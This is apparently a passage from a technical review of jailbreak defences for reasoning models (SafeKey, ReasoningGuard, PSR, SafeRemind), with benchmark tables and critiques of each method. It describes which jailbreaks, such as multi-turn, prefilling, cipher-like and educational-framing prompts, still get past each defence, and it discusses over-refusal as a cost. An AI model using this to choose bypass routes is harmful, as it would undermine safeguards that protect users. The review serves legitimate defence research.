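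SafeKey's largest gains were on WildJailbreak and prefilling, where it cut the harmfulness rate by a third to three-fifths compared with STAR-1 alone. It largely preserved general abilities. The 8B model lost 1 to 3 points on each of the three ability tests compared with STAR-1 fine-tuning, but ended up about level with the original R1-8B.

The results are poor for multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over a long conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning made the 7B and 8B models more vulnerable to these attacks, and SafeKey did little more than reverse this. On R1-8B, 61 of the 143 conversations ended in a fully harmful response before any safety training, 69 did after STAR-1, and 57 did after SafeKey. Some of the test conversations were chosen because they had succeeded against R1-8B, which should make the original model look worse than it is, so SafeKey's improvement of four conversations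 over that model is very small.

SafeKey also made the models refuse more harmless questions. Training on STAR-1 had already lowered the 8B model's XSTest score by 14 points, and SafeKey lowered it further, from 82.6 to 78.2, the equivalent of 11 of the 250 questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which cover few borderline cases.

SafeKey seems to have made the models somewhat better at telling jailbreaks from harmless questions, as well as more cautious. If we pair WildJailbreak with XSTest and count every response that scores below 5 as a refusal, d′ rises from about 0.9 to 1.3 on the 7B model, from 1.5 to 1.7 on the 8B model and from 2.0 to 2.2 on the 14B model. This calculation is rough because a response that scores 4 still contains prohibited content.

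These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues, using Llama Guard, reported that R1-7B gave safe responses to 87.6% of WildJailbreak prompts after STAR-1 training, whereas Zhou and colleagues found fully harmful responses to 42.0%. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 WildJailbreak responses by hand, they judged 19 harmful. Llama Guard had flagged 13 of these and GPT-4o 17, which explains part of the gap. The 915 harmless examples that Wang and colleagues left out of their main training run may explain more of it.

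Zhou and colleagues collected all of their attacks in advance, taking the multi-turn conversations and prefilled openings from attacks on Llama 3-8B and R1-8B. They adapted none of them to SafeKey, so they did not test an attacker who knew of the defence. Other researchers can run this test because the weights of the 8B model are public, as *SafeKey-8B*.

### The safety head does most of the work

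Zhou and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two added objectives. The table gives the average harmfulness rate over the six tests.

| Training | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 only | 25.6 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| With Query-Mask Modeling | 24.8 | 22.3 | 14.2 |
| With Dual-Path Safety Head | 18.5 | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| With both | 17.8 | 16.3 | 11.1 |

The safety head alone provides more than 90% of the improvement on every model. Query-Mask Modeling adds another 0.4 to 0.7 points. On the 8B model, that is about seven responses out of 1,297, which could easily be chance.

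Query-Mask Modeling has some effect by itself, mainly on the 14B model. To check whether this was just the result of extra practice at writing key sentences, Zhou and colleagues gave the models the same extra training on K but left the request visible. The average harmfulness rate across the three models was then 22.4%, compared with 22.1% for STAR-1 alone and 20.4% with the request hidden, so the improvement comes from hiding the request.

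These results complicate the idea behind SafeKey. The objective that trains the key sentence directly contributes little. The most effective objective changes how the model represents the request and the restatement, which come before the key sentence, and does not use the key sentence itself. The aha moment may be mostly a visible sign of something the model has already computed.

Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the head that reads X and U with one that averages the hidden states of the whole example, including the rest of the reasoning and the answer. This gave the worst safety of the variants they tested, probably because the head can predict the label from the example's refusal without any improvement in the early hidden states. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) intervenes even earlier. It also trains a linear head on averaged hidden states, but only from the request,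 and uses refusal probabilities from a separate classifier as the labels.

### Changes inside the model

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs that the training had worked as intended. They began with attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. For 20 prompts from StrongREJECT and 20 from WildJailbreak, they measured how much weight the tokens of K gave to the restatement in the last layer:

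A_KU = (1/|K|) Σ Σ Attn(i, j), summed over tokens i in K and j in U.

They used the same responses for both models, so differences in wording can't explain the result. SafeKey's attention to the restatement was higher by at most 0.006, on a base of about 0.09. Attention to the request stayed close to 0.4. The change is in the direction Zhou and colleagues wanted, but it is tiny, and attention in one layer only loosely indicates what influences the output.

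To test the effect on hidden states, Zhou and colleagues trained a variant in which only the heads could learn and the model stayed fixed. The heads' loss barely fell in this variant, but was consistently lower when the model was trained too. They conclude that SafeKey strengthens the safety signal in the hidden states. It probably does, although training more weights normally lowers the loss anyway. The original hidden states may also contain more safety information than the fixed variant's loss suggests. If the heads used the same very low learning rate as the rest of the model (0.00001), the weights of a new linear layer would hardly have changed in such a short run. A more informative test would compare how accurately fully trained probes classify new jailbreaks before and after SafeKey.

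Finally, Zhou and colleagues fed the models harmful responses that the original R1 models had written and compared their next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. SafeKey was further from the original model than the STAR-1 version was at every position up to the 50th token, which fits with its better resistance to prefilling. But they ran the comparison only on harmful text, so we can't tell from it whether SafeKey also moved further from the original model on harmless requests, as its XSTest scores suggest.

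### Retests by other researchers

Lee and colleagues trained seven models with SafeKey and, separately, with plain STAR-1, as baselines for ThinkSafe. They averaged the rates of harmful responses on three tests with the rate of over-refusal on XSTest, so a lower score is better. SafeKey beat STAR-1 on only three of the seven. On R1-7B it scored 33.0 to STAR-1's 38.0, but on R1-8B it scored 20.9 to STAR-1's 13.6. The R1-8B model trained with SafeKey also had a higher rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak, 30.9% compared with 17.6% for STAR-1.

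The setup of this apparent failed replication put SafeKey at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained on the 1,000 harmful examples without the 915 harmless ones, so the safety head had only one label to learn. It could bring its loss close to zero by labeling everything harmful, which would not teach the model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. They also used LoRA, which may not have let training change the hidden states enough. A fair replication would need the harmless examples and full fine-tuning. The benefit may also depend on the starting model. When Ri and colleagues retested SafeKey on four newer models, some complied with harmful requests more often afterwards.

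## ReasoningGuard: choosing the moment from the model's attention

SafeKey trains a model to object to a harmful request in the first sentence after restating it. ReasoningGuard inserts a reminder at about the same point and needs no training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that built STAR-1) posted the method in August 2025 and published the final version, *ReasoningGuard* (2026), at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The method uses the model's attention to decide where to insert the reminder and to choose among ten possible continuations.

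### Attention and attention sinks

Each layer of a model computes attention in several parallel heads. A head scores how relevant each token up to i is to token i, and the weight that token i gives to token j is then

A(i, j) = exp(score_ij) / Σ exp(score_im), summed over m = 1, …, i.

These weights always add up to one, even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. Most of the surplus weight goes to the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they limited Llama-2-13B to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens available lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well (5.60), so the effect depends far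 more on the tokens' position than on their meaning.

Citing earlier work, Wang and colleagues instead treat a sink as a sign that the model is moving from one phase of its text to the next. In their account, the model often recognizes a malicious request while restating it, but harmful steps still appear later, when it explores ways to answer. They therefore look for a sink near the start of the thinking and insert the reminder there.

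ReasoningGuard uses the term "attention sink" loosely. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries very little meaning. One test it cites requires a token to attract 1,000 times the average attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also finds that sinks store surplus attention that may carry no information. ReasoningGuard picks the most attended token in a short window, and every window has such a token whether or not it contains a sink.

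Strict sinks are also rare in the middle of a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched for sinks that form partway through the network and often appear deep into a chain of thought. Across 30 long mathematics traces, they found 75 in R1-14B and none in R1-8B or Phi-4-reasoning. ReasoningGuard reduced harmful output on all three models, so it probably doesn't depend on strict sinks.

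### Finding the insertion point

The window starts at the beginning of the thinking. Its length is W = min(λN, 25) tokens, where N is the length of the prompt and λ is a scaling factor that had little effect between 1 and 3. For each token j in the window except the last, ReasoningGuard computes the average attention that it receives from later tokens:

ā_j = (1 / (H Z_j)) Σ Σ A_h(i, j), summed over the heads h = 1, …, H of the last layer and the Z_j tokens i that follow j in the window.

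The reminder goes directly after the token with the highest average, and the method discards anything the model had already written beyond that point.

The table shows an example with made-up weights for one attention head and a window of five tokens. The rows don't add up to one because the table leaves out each token's attention to itself and to the prompt.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
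|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 2 | 0.5 | | | |
| From token 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| From token 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | |
| From token 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average received | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Token 3 has the highest score, so the reminder would follow it. The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which is that token 4's average comes from a single weight. If token 5 had given 0.6 to token 4 and 0.1 to token 3, token 4 would have scored higher, by 0.60 to 0.35. Tokens often attend strongly to their immediate neighbours, so the formula may favour positions near the end of the window, and the 25-token limit may largely determine where the reminder goes.

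Wang and colleagues checked the chosen points by hand, with two annotators scoring the text before each insertion from 1 to 5. The annotators started from 4 if the text contained the model's whole restatement of the request and from 2 if it did not, then adjusted for details such as a break in mid-sentence. The average was between 4.1 and 4.5 on both models tested, so the method usually inserts the reflection after the model has restated the request.

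### The phrase and the ten continuations

The inserted phrase consists of the word "Wait", a reminder to be a responsible AI that does not generate harmful or misleading content, and the question "So, should I even be answering this?" In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare it with other texts by testing R1-8B on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Scores are average harmfulness on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5.

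| Inserted text | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.54 | 2.60 |
| ReasoningGuard's phrase | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Thinking Intervention's sentence | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| The same, with "Wait" and the question | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| SAFEPATH's primer | 3.14 | 2.10 |
| The same, with "Wait" and the question | 2.36 | 1.54 |
| A remark about following the user's instructions | 2.60 | 1.98 |
| A remark about a good restaurant nearby | 2.48 | 1.78 |
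| "Abrakadabra!" | 3.12 | 2.60 |

The question at the end seems to help, since adding it and "Wait" improved both rival sentences. Oddly, a remark about a restaurant reduced harm more than "Let's think about safety first" did. With 50 requests this could be chance, but it may also mean that any interruption sometimes diverts the model from its task. SAFEPATH's primer also does much better in its usual place at the very start of the thinking, where it scored 1.48 for reasoning and 1.32 for answers on the same benchmark.

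After the phrase, the model generates ten continuations, and ReasoningGuard ranks them by how much attention they pay to it. If the phrase occupies ℓ tokens from position t_inj, and the scored part of continuation p runs for B tokens from position t_0, the Injection Attention Score is

IAS(p) = (1/B) Σ γ_t a_t, summed over t = t_0, …, t_0 + B − 1,

where a_t is the total attention from token t to the phrase, averaged over the heads of the last layer, and γ_t = (t + 1)/ℓ gives later tokens more weight.

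Suppose the phrase has four tokens and the scored part covers positions 8 to 10, so the weights are 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75. A continuation that gives the phrase 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of its attention scores (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.55)/3 = 0.73. One that gives it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores (0.45 + 0.75 + 1.10)/3 = 0.77 and wins, because its attention to the phrase is highest where the weight is largest. The weighting matters less in real use, where γ rises by only about half between positions 50 and 74, for example.

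Scoring ends at the next "sink", which is found in the same way as the insertion point, so the method compares short stretches of reflection rather than complete responses. The model then continues from the stretch with the best score.

Sampling several continuations matters because the reminder alone is unreliable. Wang and colleagues print ten continuations for a request about secretly poisoning someone, all written after the same reminder. Three received a harmfulness score of 1, two a score of 2, and five a score of 4 or 5. Several of the worst began by supposing that the user was writing fiction. Across AdvBench, continuations with a high IAS were almost always safe, while those with a low IAS could be either safe or harmful. Picking the continuation with the highest IAS can therefore work well, even though a low IAS is a poor predictor of harm. Sampling more than five continuations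 made little difference.

### Comparing three insertion points

To test whether the attention step is worth including, Wang and colleagues also inserted the phrase at two fixed places in R1-8B's output. Each cell gives the result for the reasoning and then for the final answer. SorryBench is a broad collection of unsafe requests, and its figures are the share the model fulfilled.

| Insertion point | AdvBench harmfulness rate | SorryBench fulfilled | XSTest F1 |
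|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the thinking | 0% / 4% | 4% / 24% | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 6% / 4% | 18% / 45% | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Chosen from attention | 2% / 2% | 4% / 16% | 0.89 / 0.81 |

The F1 score combines performance on XSTest's safe and unsafe questions. A model that answered everything would score 0.67, so 0.56 is very poor. Adding the safety reflection before the model has restated the question makes it refuse many harmless questions. Adding it at the attention-chosen point is about as safe as adding it at the start, and avoids most of these refusals.

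The comparison with inserting the phrase after the first sentence is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues print four full examples of ReasoningGuard on R1-8B, and in three of them the point chosen from attention is the end of the first sentence. If that is typical, the two methods should perform similarly, yet the model fulfilled 45% of SorryBench requests with one and 16% with the other. The ten-way sampling could explain the gap if the fixed-position versions didn't use it, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did. Testing a version that inserts the phrase after a fixed number of tokens, with the same sampling, would show how much the attention step adds.

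### Nine other defences

Wang and colleagues compared ReasoningGuard with nine defences. Two are versions of SAFEPATH, one trained and one with its primer inserted at run time. The others include Thinking Intervention, SafeKey and four methods that predate reasoning models. Of those four, SafeDecoding uses a second model to steer the first few tokens, Paraphrase has GPT-4o reword the prompt, Self-Reminder puts a safety reminder in the prompt, and SmoothLLM perturbs several copies of the prompt and combines the responses.

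Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the ninth, RealSafe-R1, by having DeepSeek-R1 answer harmful prompts under an instruction to look for risks while thinking and refuse clearly if it found any. They first tried giving R1 written safety policies, as in deliberative alignment, but it sometimes avoided a strict rule by assigning the request to a more lenient category. They removed responses without an explicit refusal, then fine-tuned DeepSeek's smaller models on the remaining 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.

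The next table shows average harm in reasoning, then in answers, across AdvBench, SorryBench and four kinds of jailbreak. The last two columns are for the 7B and 8B models.

| Defence | Harm, R1-7B | Harm, R1-8B | Safe questions fully refused | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 / 46.4 | 26.1 / 41.8 | 2% / 0% | 92.9 / 85.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.5 / 37.7 | 26.6 / 41.8 | 0% / 0% | 91.8 / 81.8 |
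| Paraphrase | 26.2 / 40.5 | 22.5 / 38.5 | 4% / 0% | 85.5 / 81.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 21.0 / 29.9 | 21.6 / 32.7 | 8% / 8% | 52.7 / 32.7 |
| Self-Reminder | 8.4 / 19.7 | 17.5 / 29.8 | 6% / 0% | 74.5 / 71.8 |
| SAFEPATH, inserted | 9.9 / 17.8 | 11.0 / 31.0 | 14% / 8% | 90.0 / 77.3 |
| SAFEPATH, trained | 2.5 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 41.8 | 30% / 40% | 93.6 / 90.9 |
| SafeKey | 2.9 / 11.1 | 3.5 / 17.8 | 14% / 4% | 93.6 / 83.6 |
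| Thinking Intervention | 0.8 / 10.1 | 0.7 / 15.7 | 50% / 30% | 83.6 / 85.5 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0.7 / 7.7 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 40% / 24% | 93.6 / 86.4 |
| ReasoningGuard | 0.3 / 4.6 | 0.4 / 5.7 | 36% / 8% | 84.5 / 86.4 |

ReasoningGuard has the least harmful reasoning on both models and the safest answers on R1-7B, but RealSafe-R1's answers are safer on R1-8B. Some of these differences are small. AdvBench and each jailbreak contributed only 50 prompts, so one harmful response adds 2 points to that test's result.

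It is important to measure reasoning and answers separately, because answers were more harmful than reasoning under almost every defence, sometimes by a wide margin. The trained SAFEPATH version of R1-8B had almost no harmful reasoning, but its answers were as harmful as those of the undefended model. It also refused 40% of the safe questions. This combination is another sign that SAFEPATH's published results don't transfer well. Elsewhere, much of the gap between reasoning and answers comes from Mousetrap, which disguises requests in cipher-like prompts. On R1-8B, it produced harmful answers in 74% of cases without a defence, 80% with SafeKey and 10% with ReasoningGuard.

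In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report weaker averages for jailbreaks that use requests from SorryBench. On R1-8B, ReasoningGuard reduced the average share of fulfilled requests from 80.9% to 29.1%, while RealSafe-R1 reduced it to 8.2%. Under the PAIR attack, the model still fulfilled 52.3% of requests with ReasoningGuard. On the larger models, ReasoningGuard's average was slightly worse than RealSafe-R1's on R1-14B (38.2% against 34.5%) but better on R1-32B (25.5% against 34.5%).

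Wang and colleagues also tested guard models that check the finished text, though only on direct requests. On R1-8B, harm in answers averaged 27.1 with Llama Guard 3, 22.7 with the more elaborate GuardReasoner and 8.0 with ReasoningGuard. Adding Llama Guard to ReasoningGuard lowered the average only to 6.8.

### More refusals on harmless questions

Wang and colleagues say that ReasoningGuard avoids exaggerated safety, their term for over-refusal. The claim is reasonable for R1-8B, which fully refused 8% of the safe XSTest questions. But R1-7B fully refused 36% with ReasoningGuard and 2% without a defence, and the share it answered in full fell from 96% to 54%.

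Their F1 score partly hides this because it leaves out partial refusals. R1-7B's reasoning fully complied with only 4% of safe questions and partially refused 94%, but its F1 score is still 0.80. Many of those partial refusals may be harmless, because the inserted phrase adds some doubt to every chain of thought.

RealSafe-R1 has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of safe XSTest questions answered in full fell from 90.8% to 56.8% on the 8B model and from 90.0% to 9.6% on the 7B model. They call the increase in refusals slight, which understates it. The drop was smaller on the 32B model, from 94.0% to 79.2%. They suggest that a lack of harmless examples in their training data may be the cause.

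d′ measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, separately from how readily it refuses. We can estimate it from the average harm in answers and the refusal rate on the safe XSTest questions, counting anything short of a full answer as a refusal. On R1-7B, d′ is about 1.8 both with and without ReasoningGuard. On R1-8B, it rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4. So most of the safety gain comes from refusing more. RealSafe-R1 does worse, with 1.0 on R1-7B and 2.2 on R1-8B. These figures are rough because the harm average mixes two kinds of score and Wang and colleagues used only about 50 safe questions.

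An example in the paper shows a milder drawback. When asked for a good way to steal the show on stage, R1-8B with ReasoningGuard interpreted the idiom correctly and answered. But its reasoning turned away from "negative connotations" and toward making a good first impression, so the user got safer and more general advice than they had asked for.

### Speed, reasoning and newer models

On AdvBench, ReasoningGuard increased the time per token by 5% on R1-7B and 9% on R1-8B. The ten continuations add at most about 10 × 25 = 250 tokens, because scoring stops early. On harmful requests, the average total fell from 1,019 tokens to 791, probably because refusals are short. There is no such reduction on harmless requests. For a mathematics problem with 3,000 tokens of thinking, 250 extra tokens would add about 8%, but for a quick factual question they could exceed the length of the response.

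ReasoningGuard's effect on reasoning varies by model. R1-7B's MATH500 score fell from 92.9 to 84.5, while R1-8B's rose by about a point and the two larger models lost about two points each. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 110 problems, which would mean R1-7B solved about nine fewer. SAFEPATH's inserted primer lowered R1-7B's score less, to 90.0.

Three newer models from 2025, Phi-4-reasoning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, already gave nearly harmless answers to AdvBench, with average scores of 1.00 to 1.30 out of 5, so there was less to gain. ReasoningGuard reduced the average share of SorryBench requests they fulfilled from 36.4% to 23.5%, while Self-Reminder, which only adds text to the prompt, reduced it to 24.2%. ReasoningGuard's safety advantage over this much simpler method therefore nearly disappears on these models. It may still strike a better balance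 between safety, over-refusal and mathematical ability, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the last two on these models.

Later model designs may also change the attention patterns that ReasoningGuard relies on. Su and colleagues list several models built to weaken attention sinks, including Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and LongCat-Flash. ReasoningGuard could still find a most-attended token in these models, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether that token would fall at a useful point for adding safety reflection.

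### A failure and an untested attacker

Wang and colleagues show one case in which ReasoningGuard failed. The prompt requested help with a defamatory letter and presented the task as teaching material. ReasoningGuard inserted its question in the middle of the model's second sentence, right after "I'm a bit confused because". The model responded by citing the educational purpose. Its reasoning later returned, without another prompt, to whether such a letter was harmful, but concluded that a course might need it, and the model wrote the material. The judge gave the reasoning a 3 and the answer a 5, the worst score. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as rare and not significantly toxic, but the second description is hard to reconcile with a score of 5.

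Because the phrase is a question, the model still makes the decision, and a prompt that includes a good excuse can also supply the answer. Wang and colleagues generated attack prompts for each model but report no test against an attacker who knew about the phrase or how ReasoningGuard places it. Zhang and colleagues tested RealSafe-R1 with PAIR and a persuasion-based method, but not with an attack designed around its training.

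## PSR and SafeRemind: reminders at intervals or when the model grows certain

ReasoningGuard inserts its reminder once, within the first 25 tokens of the thinking. The chain of thought can run for thousands of tokens after that, during which the model can drift back towards helping. Two other methods keep checking the text as the model writes. Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), which Phan, Li and Lei (2025) introduced in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, does so at fixed intervals. SafeRemind, which Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, adds a reminder at a line break where the model is nearly certain of its next token.

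### A check every 32 tokens

PSR pauses generation after every 32 tokens and puts the text so far into a template: "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful. The text … is". It then compares only the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word, without letting the model write a reply. If "harmless" has a probability of 0.05 and "harmful" has 0.02, the text passes, even though the model would probably have written something else.

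After a pass, PSR deletes the template and the model continues as if nothing had happened. After a failure, PSR also discards everything back to the last checkpoint that passed, and generation restarts from there. In effect, the output comes from the distribution

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) × Π 1[the text passes check i], multiplied over all checks i,

where p(x) is the model's ordinary probability of writing x, and the indicator 1[·] is zero for any text that fails. PSR therefore works as a filter. It differs from a safety aha moment in that the model never continues from the reflection, because the reflection is no longer in the text.

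Phan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a plain restart would produce the same 32 tokens again. They mention a safe fallback response as an alternative to resampling, and Ri and colleagues, who adapted the code, mention an optional penalty on tokens that PSR has already discarded. It's unclear how much of the safety gain comes from better continuations and how much from the fallback or the penalty.

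### Predicting how many checks a prompt needs

Checking takes time, so Phan and colleagues limit the number of checks, N, and train a small three-layer network to choose N for each prompt from the model's hidden state for that prompt. To produce training labels, they ran PSR on harmful prompts and recorded how many checks it took before one failed. Harmless prompts got the label 0. The network learns to predict these labels by minimizing squared error.

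They tested the predictor on AdvBench requests, with each response already started with ten compliant tokens, and measured running time on summaries of harmless chat conversations from SamSum. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was 8% with the predictor and the summaries took about 4,000 seconds. With a single check on every prompt, attack success was 10% and the summaries took 4,822 seconds. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor kept attack success below 3% and the summaries took 2,752 seconds, compared with about 4,220 for two checks.

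The savings come from prompts that the predictor labels harmless, since those get no checks. A chat summary is easy to label harmless. The harmless half of the training data consisted of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions, which look nothing like an attack, so the test provides little evidence about borderline prompts. A jailbreak that looks harmless to the predictor would also skip the checks.

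### PSR's results come from ordinary chat models

Phan and colleagues tested PSR on Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. None of these is a reasoning model, so PSR checked answers rather than chains of thought. Each table cell gives attack success with no checks, with one check, and with checks until the end of the response. The HEx-PHI row uses harmful requests with a harmful opening to the response already written. The other rows show results for jailbreaks.

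| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.5 / 11.1 / 5.9 | 44.4 / 6.8 / 3.2 |
| GCG | 73.9 / 33.8 / 15.8 | 43.5 / 5.5 / 3.4 |
| AutoDAN | 72.9 / 4.0 / 0.0 | 27.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| PAIR | 28.6 / 26.5 / 18.4 | 36.7 / 25.5 / 20.4 |
| DeepInception | 86.6 / 67.6 / 29.1 | 88.7 / 3.4 / 0.6 |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4 / 92.3 / 60.5 | 93.3 / 67.6 / 30.2 |
| Language games | 88.6 / 85.2 / 46.2 | 95.8 / 93.2 / 84.8 |

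A single check after 32 tokens achieves most of the gain on HEx-PHI and AutoDAN. PSR's main weakness, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't catch harm the model itself doesn't recognize. The last two rows show this with CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, and the language games, which wrap them in a set of rules. On Qwen2.5-14B, CodeChameleon succeeded 31.5% of the time with PSR and never with PromptGuard, a small classifier that reads only the prompt. PSR did about as well as NemoGuard, the strongest guard model, with each better on three of the eight jailbreaks and ties on two, but NemoGuard requires a second model with 8 billion parameters.

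PSR barely changed scores on mathematics, science and general knowledge. However, Phan and colleagues report no over-refusal test, and one result suggests they needed one. On the language games, PSR cut attack success from 99.6% to 1.3% on the base version of Llama, which has had no safety training, but only to 46.2% on the instruction-tuned version. The base model may be better at detecting harm, or it may classify any strange text as harmful. Testing both models on harmless questions that sound alarming would help distinguish these explanations.

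Some of the remaining "violations" are also not very harmful. Phan and colleagues give two examples from the MaliciousInstructions test set, one about using tax shelters to reduce taxable income and one about marijuana edibles. The Qwen models and GPT-4o answered both.

### Entropy at a line break

SafeRemind times its reminder by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the model gives each possible token v a probability p_v, the entropy is

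H = −Σ p_v ln p_v, summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The table shows two invented distributions for the first word of a new paragraph.

| Next word | Confident model | Uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| "So" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "But" | 0 | 0.10 |
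| Entropy | 0.39 | 1.28 |

In the confident case, "First" contributes −0.90 ln 0.90 = 0.09, and "So" and "Wait" contribute 0.15 each. In the uncertain case, the four words contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23.

Each time the model writes a line break in its thinking, SafeRemind computes H for the next token. If H is below a threshold γ and SafeRemind has inserted fewer than k reminders, it picks a reminder at random from a set and appends it. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues set k = 1 and γ = 0.5, so the confident distribution above would trigger a reminder and the uncertain one would not. The set contained only one reminder, so SafeRemind always used the same one.

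That reminder begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and then instructs the model not to respond to 14 kinds of content, from violent crimes to code interpreter misuse. It also warns that a disclaimer may not be enough. The list follows the categories of the guard model Llama Guard 3 almost item for item. Llama Guard 3 is also the main judge in the experiments, so the reminder gives the model nearly the same criteria used to judge its responses.

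### What comes before self-questioning

Kim and colleagues chose this trigger after studying how R1-7B responded to the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors. They kept 87 usable responses, of which Llama Guard 3 classified 49 as safe and 38 as unsafe. GPT-4.1 then labelled each paragraph of R1-7B's thinking as a question about safety, a safe step, a harmful step, or neutral.

| Paragraphs | In safe responses | In unsafe responses |
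|---|---|---|
| Question | 69 (15%) | 23 (4%) |
| Safe | 100 (22%) | 28 (5%) |
| Harmful | 177 (39%) | 421 (80%) |
| Neutral | 110 (24%) | 51 (10%) |

Kim and colleagues describe questions as prevalent in safe responses and nearly absent from unsafe ones. "Nearly absent" is a little strong, because the 38 unsafe responses contained 23 questions, more than one for every two responses. Questions were also the kind of paragraph most likely to be followed immediately by a safe one. This fits the idea that self-questioning makes the model safer, but it is only a correlation.

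The table shows that GPT-4.1 labelled 39% of the paragraphs harmful even in responses that ended safely. Reasoning models often explore a harmful request before they reject it, so PSR, which deletes harmful text from the thinking, may interrupt reasoning that would have ended in a refusal.

Average entropy was lower just before a question (1.296) than before the other kinds of paragraph (1.473, p = 0.032). Kim and colleagues call low-entropy points "decision-locking" points, where the model has committed to a course and is unlikely to reconsider unless prompted. SafeRemind inserts its reminder at these points.

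The data only weakly support the idea that low entropy marks a commitment to harm. If it did, entropy should be clearly lower before harmful paragraphs than before safe ones, but the averages were close, at 1.451 and 1.482. Low entropy instead preceded self-questioning in the model's reasoning, so SafeRemind may be inserting reminders where the model was already most likely to write one.

There is also a more mundane explanation. Entropy measures certainty about the next token, not about whether to help. If "First" and "Wait" swapped probabilities in the confident distribution above, the entropy would still be 0.39, but the model would be about to object. Self-questioning tends to open with stock words such as "Wait" and "But", and *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that common phrases and standard templates typically have low entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds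 that the lowest-entropy tokens mostly finish a word or phrase, while the highest-entropy tokens act as forks where the reasoning can take different directions, which suggests that the decisions happen at high entropy.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The comparison rests on 92 questions from at most 87 responses, and paragraphs from the same response are not independent. If Kim and colleagues singled out questions because their average was the lowest of four, a standard correction for that choice would raise the p-value to about 0.13. Both averages are also far above the threshold of 0.5, so they are weak evidence about the moments when SafeRemind intervenes. Kim and colleagues later describe the same trigger as a sign of "latent internal conflict", which is nearly the opposite of commitment.

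### Results for SafeRemind

The reminder works well regardless of what the trigger means. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged safe, for the original model, the SafeChain version and SafeRemind. HarmBench is another standard set of harmful requests.

| Test | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors | 53.0 / 74.0 / 90.0 | 67.0 / 83.0 / 98.0 |
| HarmBench | 45.0 / 70.0 / 90.5 | 57.5 / 75.0 / 95.0 |
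| AdvBench | 51.9 / 83.3 / 93.5 | 71.0 / 84.8 / 98.1 |
| XSTest (harmful questions) | 75.0 / 82.5 / 96.5 | 76.5 / 87.0 / 99.0 |

SafeRemind needs no training, yet on every test it beat SafeChain, which uses 40,000 training examples. Some of that lead may come from the overlap between the reminder and the judge's categories, but probably not most of it. The share of R1-7B's HarmBench answers containing a stock refusal phrase also rose, from 37.5% to 80.5%.

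Kim and colleagues also tested three models with 32 billion parameters. On HarmBench, SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers from 64.5% to 100% for R1-32B and from 78.5% to 98.5% for QwQ. AM-Thinking-v1, an open reasoning model, improved only from 78.5% to 84.5%, and on XSTest's harmful questions it got slightly worse, from 88.5% to 85.0%. Kim and colleagues say the safety improvements grow with model size. Within the R1 family, the final scores rise with size, but the improvements shrink from 45.5 points at 7B to 37.5 at 8B and 35.5 at 32B.

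### Does the timing matter?

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments on timing with R1-7B. In one, they put the reminder at fixed positions in the text. In the other, they varied the entropy threshold and reversed the rule, so that the reminder appeared when entropy was high. They measured mathematical performance only at the default threshold and for the fixed positions.

| Where the reminder goes | Safe on JBB-Behaviors | Safe XSTest questions refused | MATH500 |
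|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4 |
| In the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2 |
| Fixed place in the thinking | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6 |
| In the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4 |
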